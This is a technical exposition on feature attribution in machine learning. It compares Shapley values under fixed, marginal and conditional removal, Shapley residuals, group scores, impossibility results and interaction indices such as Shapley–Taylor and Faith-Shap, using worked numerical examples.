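The difference is clearest when the model ignores a variable. Suppose that f = x1, that x2 always equals x1, and that both average 0 in the data. The input is (1,1).

With a fixed baseline of zero or with marginal sampling, the output is 1 if variable 1 is present and 0 otherwise. Variable 1 has a dividend of 1, and the other dividends are zero. With conditional sampling, knowing x2 is as good as knowing x1, so v({2}) is also 1. Each variable then has a dividend of 1, and the pair has a dividend of

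1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

The model does not use x2, so it has no interaction between x1 and x2. The interaction effect of −1 comes entirely from the data. This is the same game as "x1 or x2" at (1,1), where the negative dividend also corrected a double count.

| Removal | Variable added first | Shapley value | Occlusion-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline or marginal | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Conditional | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) |

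The three division rules agree on the game without an interaction effect and disagree completely on the game with one. Occlusion-1 with conditional sampling never assigns credit to an unused variable, because the remaining variables already determine the output. In this example, however, it also assigns no credit to x1.

Under conditional sampling, an unused variable that is imperfectly correlated with a used one still gets some credit, though less than an exact copy would. Fumagalli and colleagues derive the dividends for linear models of two normally distributed variables. If both variables have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the dividends for f = x1 at (1,1) under conditional sampling are 1 for x1, ρ for x2 and −ρ for the pair. The Shapley scores are 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2, so with a correlation of 0.5 the unused variable receives a quarter of the output.

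They also ran a simulation with four variables, one of which the model did not use. When every pair had a correlation of 0.9, conditional sampling gave all four equally high pure effects. The full effects were small, because the other three variables could stand in for whichever one was removed.

Two users who both report "SHAP values" may therefore be reporting different quantities. Lundberg and Lee define these values by conditional sampling. To compute them, they first replace conditional sampling with marginal sampling, which is exact if the variables are independent. They then replace marginal sampling with a fixed baseline, the average input, which is exact if the model is linear. In the copied-variable example, the definition gives (1/2, 1/2) and the first approximation gives (1, 0). More samples will not close that gap, because the variables are not independent.

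Covert and colleagues defend the conditional version as the only one consistent with the axioms of probability. In the x1·x2 example, marginal sampling gives v({1}) = 1/2 when x1 is 1 and 0 when x1 is 0. These values average to 1/4, but the average output when nothing is known is 1/2 if the absent variables are drawn together. Conditional sampling gives 1 and 0, which average to the correct 1/2. The scores from conditional sampling describe how much an observer learns about the output from each variable's value.

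Conditional sampling therefore suits a user who wants to know what information the variables carry. An auditor checking whether a lending model's decisions track a protected attribute may welcome a nonzero score for it, even if the model uses only a proxy. To check whether the model uses the attribute itself, the auditor should choose a fixed baseline or marginal sampling, since the conditional score could wrongly suggest a violation.

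### What conditional sampling does to the axioms

In the conditional game, the null-variable axiom no longer guarantees a score of zero for a variable that the model ignores, as the copied variable shows. Sundararajan and Najmi tested the effect on records of 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of the ten variables, yet the seven unused ones had nonzero conditional Shapley values.

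They also found that conditional scores computed directly from the training data are extremely sensitive to sparse data. If every value of the input is unique in the data, fixing any one variable leaves only the input itself. Whichever variable is fixed first therefore gets the whole difference from the average output. Each variable is equally likely to be first, so they all score the same, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Averaging over patients with similar values reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how close values must be to count as similar.

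Scores can also move in the wrong direction. In the model 100·x1 + x2, raising x2 always raises the output. But if the data consist of three equally common cases, (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1), x2's score falls from about 16 at (1,0) to about −8 at (1,1). This happens because x2 = 0 occurs only when x1 = 1, so a value of 0 for x2 predicts a high output.

Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that conditional scores violate linearity, but this example is weaker. For the input (5,5) in their data, x2 scores 22.5 for the model x2² and 0 for the model x1, but 13.25 for the sum of the two. The first two scores come from games that include only the variable each model uses. If every game includes both variables, x2 scores 11.25 and 2, which add up to 13.25 as linearity requires. The real problem is that including a variable the model doesn't use changes the other scores.

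They recommend Baseline Shapley instead, which is the Shapley value of the fixed-baseline game. They show that, under minor technical conditions, it is the only method that satisfies linearity, symmetry and the null-variable axiom, does not depend on units of measurement, and never lowers a variable's score when that variable is raised, provided the output never falls as the variable rises. If this last property is replaced with the proportionality of the Aumann–Shapley rule, Integrated Gradients is the only method that qualifies. The theorem supports using a fixed baseline, but the user must still choose one.

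### Whether a masked input represents absence

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, propose testing whether a baseline removes the interaction effects that involve the masked variable without creating new ones. Blurring may leave those effects in place, because a blurred forehead may still look like a forehead to a bird classifier. Black patches may create new effects, because several side by side may form a line that the network recognises as something else.

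Their worked example is the function w·(x1 − 2)·(x2 − 3) at (3,4), where the output is w. With the baseline (2,3), each factor becomes zero when its variable is absent, so the only effect is an interaction of w, and each variable's Shapley score is w/2. With the baseline (1,1), the baseline output is 2w, the independent effects are −4w and −3w, and the interaction effect is 6w. The Shapley scores become −w and 0. In general, if m of the variables in such a product have the wrong baseline value, a single effect can turn into as many as 2^m.

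Ren and colleagues call the simpler description the correct one. This is plausible for a single product, but a larger model may have no correct baseline in this sense. In x1·x2 + (x1 − 1)·x3, for example, the neutral value of x1 is 0 in the first product and 1 in the second, so no baseline reduces the function to its two products. Simplicity can also conflict with the user's question. A rejected loan applicant who wants a comparison with a typical successful applicant needs that applicant's values as the baseline, even if those values produce many small effects.

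They then measured how much of the original effects remained after masking, plus any new effects, relative to the original effects, where a lower value is better.

| Removal | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Baseline learned by their method | 0.22 | 0.12 |

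The familiar choices rank differently on the two datasets. Average values do better than conditional sampling on digits and much worse on photographs, so a baseline that works for one task may be poor for another. The learned baseline does best on both, but it is chosen to reduce these effects, so this result is weak evidence that it represents a missing variable better.

### The dispute over relevance

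Huang and Marques-Silva go further and reject Shapley values as measures of a feature's importance. They call a feature relevant if its value belongs to some irreducible set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* presents a decision tree with four features, in which the only irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value.

The argument depends on a link between scores and relevance. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) states explicitly that if Shapley values capture relative importance, they should be closely connected to the features that a formal method selects. Someone who uses the scores to measure shifts in the average output can reject this premise, but rejecting it is harder for someone who gives the scores to a loan officer as reasons for the decision.

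*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers several possible objections. The scores would still be wrong if relevance were defined by the smallest sets of features that guarantee the prediction, instead of by irreducible ones. The scores also don't match the features that must change to alter the prediction. For "x1 or x2" at (1,0), changing x1 alone flips the output and changing x2 alone does not, yet x2 scores −1/8.

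The paper also considers the objection that Shapley values can be defined in other ways. It replies that its counterexamples concern a well-established definition, used in Lundberg and Lee's paper among others, and that arbitrarily many such counterexamples exist. This is a fair defence of the criticism of common practice, but it does not show how often the problem occurs in trained models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* lists the distribution of functions with this problem as a subject for further research.

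The reply also doesn't show that the Shapley division is at fault, because we can keep the division and change the game. Let v(S) be 1 if the values of the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise. For "x1 or x2" at (1,0), v is 1 exactly when x1 is in S, so the Shapley scores are (1, 0). At (1,1), either value is enough, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2).

For every classifier, these scores are zero for irrelevant features and positive for relevant ones. If adding feature i to S creates a guarantee, the enlarged set contains an irreducible guaranteeing set that must include i. An irrelevant feature therefore never changes v, so its score is zero. A relevant feature changes v from 0 to 1 at least once and never lowers it, so its score is positive. However, checking whether a few pixel values guarantee a network's prediction, whatever the other pixels are, is far harder than running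 the network on one masked photograph.

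## What one score per variable leaves out

Any game a user chooses contains more information than a list of scores can hold. A game with ten variables has 1,023 dividends, one for each nonempty set of variables. The Shapley value reduces these to ten scores, each a weighted sum of dividends, so games with identical scores can still differ in 1,013 independent ways.

### Two models with the same scores

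The running example f = 2·x1 + 6·x1²·x2 + 3·x3 has Shapley scores (5, 3, 3) at (1,1,1) with a zero baseline. The additive model g = 5·x1 + 3·x2 + 3·x3 has the same scores. Predicting the output on a masked input by adding up the scores of the kept variables is therefore equivalent to using g in place of f.

| Variables kept | Sum of scores (output of g) | Output of f | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
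| {1} | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| {2} | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| {3} | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| {1,3} | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| {2,3} | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| {1,2,3} | 11 | 11 | 0 |

KernelSHAP's best fit makes the same four errors, one for each masked input that keeps only one of variables 1 and 2. Variable 2 has a score of 3 in both models, but resetting it alone lowers the output of f by 6 and the output of g by 3.

No choice of scores removes the error. Suppose variables 1 and 2 have scores a1 and a2. With variable 3 absent, the errors on {1}, {2} and {1,2} are 2 − a1, 0 − a2 and 8 − a1 − a2. The third error minus the other two is always 6, the pair's dividend, so their absolute values add up to at least 6. The same argument applies to the four inputs with variable 3 present, so the total over all inputs is at least 12. The Shapley scores reach this minimum with an error of 3 on each of four inputs. The independent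 effects (2, 0, 3) also reach it, with an error of 6 on each of two inputs.

Integrated Gradients (IG) gives f and g different scores, with (6, 2, 3) for f. But it gives the same scores as f to the linear model 6·x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3. If a method scores linear models by their coefficients, every list of scores matches some linear model, so the scores alone cannot show whether a model has interactions.

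### A score of zero for a variable that matters

For inputs of 0 and 1, the function x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 computes exclusive-or, so it outputs 1 only if exactly one variable is 1. At (1,1), with the baseline (0,0), the dividends are 1 for each variable and −2 for the pair. The Shapley value splits the pair's dividend equally, so each variable scores 1 − 1 = 0. IG also gives each variable zero, because the slope with respect to either one at (t,t) is 1 − 2t, which averages to zero as t goes from 0 to 1. Yet resetting either variable alone to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1.

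Every method that satisfies completeness and symmetry must give this answer. The output is 0 at both the input and the baseline, so completeness makes the scores sum to 0, and symmetry makes them equal, so each must be 0. Occlusion-1, which does not satisfy completeness, gives each variable −1. The null-variable axiom guarantees a score of 0 for a variable that never matters, but it also allows a score of 0 for a variable that does.

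Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a cancer-trial analysis in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival measure. A near-zero score does not establish this, though it may be true of a particular criterion. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, find that local Shapley values and LIME cannot reliably detect locally important features, even when the computation is exact and the features are independent.

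*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula for a discriminatory admissions rule. Gender g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, the department d is 1 or −1, and the university admits an applicant if g + d − 2·g·d is positive. An applicant with g = 1 and d = 1 gets 0 and is rejected, while a man applying to the same department gets 2 and is admitted. If both variables average zero in the data and are independent, the game has the same dividends as exclusive-or, so gender's score is zero for the rejected applicant.

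### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues propose the Shapley residual as a warning that a score hides interactions. Think of the masked inputs as the corners of a cube, where each edge adds one variable. The residual of variable i takes three steps to compute:

1. Write down the change in output on every edge that adds variable i, and 0 on every other edge.
2. Find the game v_i whose changes along the edges come closest to this list, in the sense of least squares.
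3. Subtract the changes in v_i from the list. The differences are the residual.

If variable i adds the same amount in every combination, some game matches the list exactly and the residual is zero. Otherwise, no game matches it exactly and the residual is nonzero. Kumar and colleagues build on a theorem by Stern and Tettenhorst, who proved that the value of v_i with all variables present is the Shapley value of variable i. The Shapley value therefore comes from projecting the variable's effects onto the nearest consistent game, and the residual is the part of those effects that the projection discards.

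For variable 1 of the running example, the calculation gives the following.

| Edge | Listed change | Change in v_1 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1, with 2 absent | 2 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Add 1, with 2 present | 8 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Add 2, with 1 absent | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Add 2, with 1 present | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Add 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With variables 1 and 2 present, v_1 is 3.5 + 1.5 = 5, the Shapley score. Variable 2 has the same residual with the signs reversed, and variable 3 has a residual of zero. The residuals of variables 1 and 2 therefore sum to zero, so no interaction connects this pair to the rest of the model.

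The residuals can distinguish models that have the same scores. Kumar and colleagues compare x1 + x2 + x3 with x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (1,1,1), using independent variables that average zero. Both models have the scores (1, 1, 1), but a small increase in x2 changes the second model's output twice as much as the same increase in x1. Only the second model has nonzero residuals, and only for x2 and x3.

A full residual contains at least as many numbers as the information it summarises. With ten variables, it has a value for each of 5,120 edges, whereas there are only 1,023 dividends. Kumar and colleagues therefore use the residual's length in their experiments. This gives one number per variable but does not identify the variable's partners. The source of a large residual can also be unclear. For the additive model x1 + 3·x2 at (1,1), where both variables have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation α, conditional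 sampling gives the scores 1 + α and 3 − α. For positive α, both residuals have length 2α, although the only interaction comes from the data, as with the copied variable.

### Scores for groups

An explanation of a photograph may score pixels or patches, and an explanation of a sentence may score word fragments or whole words. With the Shapley value, a patch's score often differs from the sum of its pixels' scores, though ideally the two would be equal.

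Suppose a model's only dividend is a three-way effect of 6. Each variable receives 2, so variables 1 and 2 together receive 4. If we merge them into one variable, the game has two players and each receives 3. The pair's total falls from 4 to 3, and variable 3's score rises from 2 to 3 although nothing about variable 3 has changed.

In general, take an effect that involves s variables, k of which belong to the group. Before merging, the group receives k/s of the effect. Afterwards it counts as one player among s − k + 1, so it receives

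1/(s − k + 1).

The two shares are equal only if k is 1 or s. A conflict therefore arises only if an effect combines at least two members of the group with at least one variable outside it. For example, if an effect involves 100 pixels and we merge 99 of them, their combined share falls from 99% to 50%.

Other methods behave differently on the three-way effect, here computed for 6·x1·x2·x3 at (1,1,1).

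| Method | Variables 1 and 2, scored separately | Merged pair | Variable 3 before | Variable 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Occlusion-1 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Banzhaf value | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The Banzhaf value averages a variable's effect over all combinations of the others with equal weight. It avoids the conflict when two variables merge, but its scores before they merge add up to 4.5 instead of 6. IG avoids the conflict for groups of any size because it moves all variables along the same straight line, whether or not the user treats them as a group. The group conflict therefore comes from the Shapley value's equal division, not from completeness.

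Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, try to explain the conflict, which they define as above by comparing scores before and after merging. They introduce a score for a group S that counts only the effects of sets T containing all of S, and gives S a share |S|/|T| of each effect. Their theorem is that the gap between this score and the members' Shapley values comes from effects that contain some but not all of the group.

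The theorem is correct, but it concerns a different gap. The next table applies both comparisons to the group of variables 1 and 2.

| Model | Sum of the members' Shapley values | Merged into one variable | Score from Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way effect of 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Running example | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 5·x1 + 3·x2 + 3·x3 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Merging produces a conflict for the three-way effect that the new score does not show. Merging causes no difficulty for the additive model, but the new score assigns the pair zero. These problems arise partly because "group effect" can mean several things. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn distinguish a group's marginal interaction, which excludes the effects of its subsets, from its total, which includes them. In the running example, the marginal interaction is 6 and the total is 8.

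The new score is more useful for measuring whether variables act as a unit. Zheng and colleagues divide the strength of the effects that contain the whole group by the strength of all effects that involve any of its members, weighting each effect by the group's share. For variables 1 and 2 of the running example, this ratio is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. In networks they trained on 20 functions with known interactions, the ratio averaged 0.95 for groups that always acted together and 0.01 for groups that never did.

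They also applied it to film reviews with the language model BERT. The phrase "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.74, while "rivaling blair", which splits the title "Blair Witch", scored 0.43. These examples illustrate the idea but are too few to show how well the ratio separates natural groups from arbitrary ones.

### Errors that no list of scores can avoid

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) extends the prediction test to every masked input of larger models. The *insertion error* of a set S is the gap between the sum of its scores and the rise in output when S is added to the baseline. The *deletion error* is the gap between the same sum and the fall in output when S is removed from the full input. For each kind of error, the paper looks for the scores that minimize the total over all sets.

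This is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Every linear program has a dual, a companion problem whose permitted solutions here each give a lower bound on the total error. You et al. state their theorems in terms of any permitted dual solution. One such solution always gives a bound of zero, so the theorems alone do not show that error is unavoidable. The evidence for unavoidable error comes from solving the programs numerically for 2 to 20 variables. The computed bounds fit exponential curves, and they conjecture that the growth is exponential.

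For the deletion error of a product of d yes-or-no variables, all equal to 1, we can calculate the minimum directly. Removing any variables lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the scores of every nonempty set would have to add up to 1, which is impossible for two or more variables. Averaging a list of scores over all reorderings of the variables never increases the total error, so we can assume that every variable has the same score a. Removing k variables then causes an error of |1 − k·a|. If d is even, a = 2/d is a best choice, and the total is

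C(d, d/2) − 1.

The total error, summed over all possible deletions, is 251 for ten variables and 184,755 for twenty, and the second figure is close to the fitted curve. This total grows exponentially, but the number of possible deletions grows faster, so the average error per deletion falls from 0.25 with ten variables to 0.18 with twenty. These errors are substantial for an output of 1, but individual predictions do not become exponentially worse.

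Under the insertion test, scores of zero are correct for the same product on every set except the full one, so the total error is at most 1. A list of scores can therefore look nearly perfect on one test and poor on the other. You et al. need a sum of two overlapping products to make the insertion error grow, and even then most insertions leave the output at zero.

The paper concludes that networks built to predict by adding up one contribution per feature cannot model high-dimensional data. Its bounds do not support this for the networks it defines, because each feature's coefficient may depend on the whole input. Such a network can give the right output for every input even if its contributions fail to predict the effect of masking features. The paper also attributes the problem to correlated features, but its proofs involve products of features, which are interactions, and make no assumption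 about correlation in the data.

Scores for groups of variables remove the error completely. The dividends, which are such scores, reproduce the output after every insertion. They also predict the effect of every deletion if we add up the scores of all groups that lose a member. You et al. prove that a polynomial whose terms involve m different sets of variables needs at most m group scores. This result becomes less useful as m grows.

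### What the scores say about behaviour near the input

The errors described so far arise when a method reduces the game to one score per variable. The game also leaves out most of the model, because it includes outputs only at actual and baseline values. A user can't learn from it what would happen if an applicant's income rose slightly.

Two models of one variable can give it the same score but respond differently to a small change in the input. The first model is x. The second is 3x up to x = 1/2 and 2 − x beyond that point. Both equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so completeness gives the variable a score of 1 in both. But if x increases slightly from 1, the first output rises and the second falls. Reporting every dividend would not reveal this difference, because a single variable has no interactions and the only nonzero dividend is the score.

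Bilodeau and colleagues turn this observation into an impossibility theorem. They consider a user who must choose between two descriptions of how the output depends on one variable near the input, such as "rising" and "falling", and who sees only the attribution scores. The theorem makes two assumptions about the setting:

- The baseline, or the distribution of baselines, puts some weight outside the neighbourhood in question.
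- The class of possible models is rich enough to continue either behaviour outside that neighbourhood in straight-line pieces, as ReLU networks of moderate size can.

It covers every method that satisfies completeness and a weak form of linearity. This weak linearity requires that, when a function is a sum of single-variable functions, each variable gets the score its own function would get. The Shapley value and IG both meet these conditions.

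The proof constructs one model for each description. Each model depends on just one variable and follows its description near the input. That variable's score is the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. Changing the function away from the input can shift that average, so we can give both models any score, including the same one. A test that uses only the score can't distinguish two models with the same score. If it answers "falling" with probability p, it is right about the falling model with probability p and about the rising one with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss.

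This is a worst-case result. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that any summary will give some pairs of models the same scores, but stress that here the two models can differ in exactly the respect the user is asking about. They also give an average-case result for models of the form a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. The score and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time if the average of xⁿ over the baselines lies between 1/2 and 1 and the baselines themselves average zero. Bilodeau and colleagues state the bound without the second condition, but it can fail when that condition is not met. For example, with n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.75, the signs disagree only about 2.5% of the time.

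Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem also affects ordinary trained networks. They used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 test examples per network. One task was to decide whether raising or lowering a feature, by up to a tenth of its range, would increase the output. The other was to decide whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. The Shapley value and IG performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

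The comparison favours local methods because both tasks concern small changes, whereas the Shapley value and IG measure a change from a baseline that may be far away. It is strong evidence against using Shapley or IG scores to advise an applicant on what to change, but it does not show that the two methods do badly at their intended task of dividing the difference from the baseline among the variables.

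Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about specific changes by running the model on the changed inputs. They prove that enough model evaluations will detect sensitivity with any desired reliability if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. In their example, checking whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output takes about 20,000 evaluations to reach 90% sensitivity.

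### Whether interactions cause methods to disagree

If methods divide interaction effects differently, interactions should be a major cause of disagreement between them. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* used a survey and a comparison to show that disagreement is common, but left its causes to future research.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, study why partial dependence, the Shapley value and permutation importance disagree. With marginal sampling, the local version of partial dependence adds a variable first, that of the Shapley value averages over all orders, and that of permutation importance adds the variable last. All three give the same scores if the model has no interactions, so any disagreement among them proves that the model has interactions.

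One of their examples outputs x0 if x1 is at least 0, and x2 otherwise, with every variable spread evenly between −1 and 1. The importance of x1, measured by the average squared score, is 0 under partial dependence, about 0.04 under the Shapley value and about 0.17 under permutation importance. Knowing x1 alone does not help predict the output, even though x1 determines whether the output is x0 or x2.

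Laberge and colleagues use a decision tree to split the data into regions where interactions are weak, then compute the scores separately in each region. In this example the tree splits at x1 = 0.02, close to the true threshold, and the methods agree strongly on both sides. They repeated the procedure for random forests and gradient-boosted trees on six real datasets, using samples of 600 points and five random seeds. They report that well-chosen regions can increase agreement between the methods.

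The formulas for these three methods already imply that the methods agree once interactions are removed. The experiments also show that real tree models can have regions with weaker interactions, and that a shallow tree can find some of them. Part of the agreement also comes from a change in the comparison, because each region has its own baselines. In the example, x1 has almost no importance within either region under any method, and its effect is visible only in the split.

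*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why these methods' scores can differ. If two methods remove variables in the same way, only interactions can make their scores differ, as in the earlier comparison of Occlusion-1 with the Shapley value. If they remove variables differently, dependence in the data is enough to make the scores differ. The paper's example is 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, where x3 is 1 or −1 with equal probability and x4 varies around x3 with variance 1. At x4 = 2, the effect of adding x4 first is 4 under marginal sampling and about 4.96 under conditional sampling, because a high x4 makes it likely that x3 is 1.

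Splitting the data on x2 makes the methods agree about x1, because the first term becomes either 3·x1 or −3·x1. Splitting on x3 makes them agree about x4. A user can therefore tell which of the two causes produces a disagreement by checking which split removes it.

Neither paper covers gradient methods, which can disagree with removal methods even on a nonlinear function of one variable. For x² at x = 1, with a zero baseline, Gradient×Input gives 2 and the Shapley value gives 1. Disagreement therefore requires interactions only among methods that share a game. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes another limit, on feature rankings, that comes from collinearity rather than interactions.

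*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) controls the amount of disagreement between explanation methods while training a network. Laberge and colleagues note that rewarding agreement in this way tends to make the network more linear. This is indirect evidence for their theory, but a linear network has neither interactions nor curvature, so the result cannot show which of the two caused the disagreement.

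Grouping variables is an alternative to splitting the data. Laberge and Ahmad prove in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* that interactions between groups cause disagreement both among explanation methods and among the metrics used to judge them. If there are no interactions between groups, a single explanation is best on every faithfulness metric they consider. In the running example, grouping variables 1 and 2 gives scores of 8 and 3 under all three conventions, but the explanation no longer distinguishes variable 1 from variable 2.

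### When single scores are enough

Some problems require exactly one number per variable. A company that splits a shared cost among departments must send each department one bill, and an insurer may want to itemise a premium similarly. The bills don't have to predict what would happen if a department left. It still matters whether the division is equal or by degree, but a complete list of interactions would not settle that choice.

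One score per variable is also enough when the model is additive around the chosen baseline. The scores then predict the output on every masked input, and methods based on the same game give the same scores. If the model is also linear, the scores determine how its output responds to any change in the inputs, which is why Bilodeau and colleagues had to exclude purely linear models from their theorem.

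In exploratory work, a score only has to suggest where to look. An engineer who sees a high score on a hospital's watermark can remove the watermark and run the model again, so a misleadingly high score wastes little more than one test. A low score is riskier, because the engineer may never run the test that would reveal an exclusive-or. Disagreement between explanations can help in this work. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) describes it as a possible source of diversity and a sign of uncertainty, but warns that someone defending an unfair decision could pick whichever explanation suits them.

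A user can look for interactions that single scores hide by comparing each variable's effect when it is added first with its effect when it is added last. This takes only 2n + 2 model outputs for n variables, or 22 for ten. If the two effects differ for any variable, the user needs scores for sets of variables as well as for single ones. Equal effects don't rule out interactions, because interactions can cancel.

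## Indices that report interactions

When a variable's effect depends on other variables, the variables can be scored together as a set. An interaction index gives a score to every set of variables up to a chosen size, including single variables. For 20 variables, an index that stops at pairs has 210 scores, whereas a full list of dividends has more than a million.

The size limit causes a problem if the model has effects among more variables than the limit allows. The running example has no effect beyond pairs, but a simple function that does is

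f = 6·x1·x2·x3

at (1,1,1), with a zero baseline. Its only nonzero dividend is the 6 units that all three variables produce together. An index that stops at pairs has no entry for this effect, so it must put the 6 units somewhere else or drop them. The best-known indices give these scores:

| Index | Each single variable | Each pair | Sum of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 2 | 3 | 15 |
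| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | 3 | 6 |
| n-Shapley values (n = 2) | −1 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated Hessians | 2/3 | 4/3 | 6 |

Suppose an index is complete and treats the three variables alike. If it assigns a to each variable and b to each pair, then 3a + 3b = 6, so a + b = 2. All the indices except the Shapley interaction index satisfy this equation. Choosing a determines b, and the choice of a has a different justification for each index.

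### The Shapley interaction index

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, credit Guillermo Owen with the version of this index for pairs, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens with the extension to larger sets in 1999. The index is built from the interaction of two variables when a set T of other variables is already present:

Δ_ij(T) = v(T∪{i,j}) − v(T∪{i}) − v(T∪{j}) + v(T).

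If T is empty, this is the pair's dividend. The same alternating sum defines Δ_S(T) for a set S of any size. The index averages it over all possible T:

I(S) = Σ_{T⊆N∖S} [ |T|!·(n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] · Δ_S(T).

The weights come from random orders in which the members of S arrive together as one block. For a single variable, the formula gives the Shapley value, which is 2 here. For variables 1 and 2, Δ is 0 if variable 3 is absent and 6 if it is present. The block arrives after variable 3 in half of the orders, so the pair scores 3.

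Its defining property is the *recursive axiom*, which requires a pair's score to equal the Shapley value of one member when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. If x2 is always present, x1 and x3 share an effect of 6, and x1 receives 3. x1 receives 0 if x2 is always absent, so the score for x1 and x2 is again 3. This axiom determines the index when combined with linearity, symmetry, the null-variable axiom and the requirement that single variables get their Shapley values.

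The scores add up to 15 units instead of 6 because the single variables already account for all 6 and the pairs add another 9. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this excess the index's main fault. For a product of n yes-or-no variables with an output of 1, the pair scores alone add up to n/2.

Dhamdhere and colleagues' other example is a majority vote that outputs 1 if at least two of three variables are present. The index gives every pair a score of 0 and the set of all three −2. A pair scores 0 because its Δ is 1 when the third variable is absent and both are needed, but −1 when the third is present and either one is enough, and these average to 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues find the zeros unexpected, since no variable can produce a 1 alone, and blame such results on the index's lack of completeness. But Faith-Shap is complete and also gives the pairs 0, with 1/3 for each single variable.

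### Shapley–Taylor

Dhamdhere and colleagues replace the recursive axiom with completeness and add an *interaction distribution* axiom. Under this axiom, if a model consists of one pure effect among the variables in a set T, any smaller subset of T must score zero unless it has the largest size that the index reports.

Together with linearity, symmetry and the null-variable axiom, these conditions determine every score. Take a pure effect of t variables and an index that reports sets of up to k variables, with k < t.

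1. Any set with a member outside the effect scores zero, by the null-variable axiom.
2. Any set of fewer than k variables scores zero, by interaction distribution.
3. The remaining sets have exactly k members. Symmetry makes their scores equal, and completeness makes each one 1/C(t,k) of the effect.

In the three-way example, each of the three pairs therefore gets a third of the 6 units. Random orders give the same answer. The method measures Δ for a pair just before the first of its members arrives, and for the pair of variables 1 and 2, variable 3 comes before both in one third of the orders.

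The score of a set below the size limit is exactly its own dividend, so it stays the same if the user raises the limit. The score of a set at the limit combines its own dividend with a share of the dividends of all larger sets that contain it. The name comes from the Taylor series, with a remainder, that expands Owen's multilinear function from all variables absent to all present. The terms of the series give the scores below the limit, and the remainder gives those at the limit.

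### Faith-Shap

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that Shapley–Taylor scores single variables only by what they do alone. Their example is a team of up to 11 people. A person working alone produces nothing. In a larger team, each member adds 1 unit, and each pair of members reduces the total by 0.1 because people sometimes fail to cooperate. The full team has 55 pairs, so it produces 11 − 5.5 = 5.5 units.

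Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, although every pair loses output by working together. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the rule that generated the numbers. A team of six produces 4.5; the Faith-Shap scores predict about 4.3, and the Shapley–Taylor scores 1.5. If each pair loses 0.2 instead, the full team produces nothing and Shapley–Taylor scores every person and pair at 0, even though a team of six would produce 3. For a person working alone, who produces 0, Shapley–Taylor is exact and Faith-Shap predicts 0.95.

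Faith-Shap fits the same regression as PolySHAP, with a coefficient for every set of variables up to the size limit. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only index that comes from such a weighted regression and satisfies linearity, symmetry, the null-variable axiom and completeness.

The three-way example is small enough to fit by hand. By completeness, b = 2 − a. With one variable kept, the fitted model predicts a. With two kept, it predicts 2a + b = a + 2. The true output is 0 in both cases, and with three variables all six partly masked inputs have equal weight. The fit therefore minimises

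3·a² + 3·(a + 2)²,

which gives a = −1 and b = 3. The next table shows what different scores predict when one adds up the scores of all reported sets within the variables kept.

| Scores | One variable kept | Two kept | All kept | Squared error over the six partly masked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | 0 | 0 | 6 | |
| Shapley value, no pairs | 2 | 4 | 6 | 60 |
| Integrated Hessians | 2/3 | 8/3 | 6 | 22.7 |
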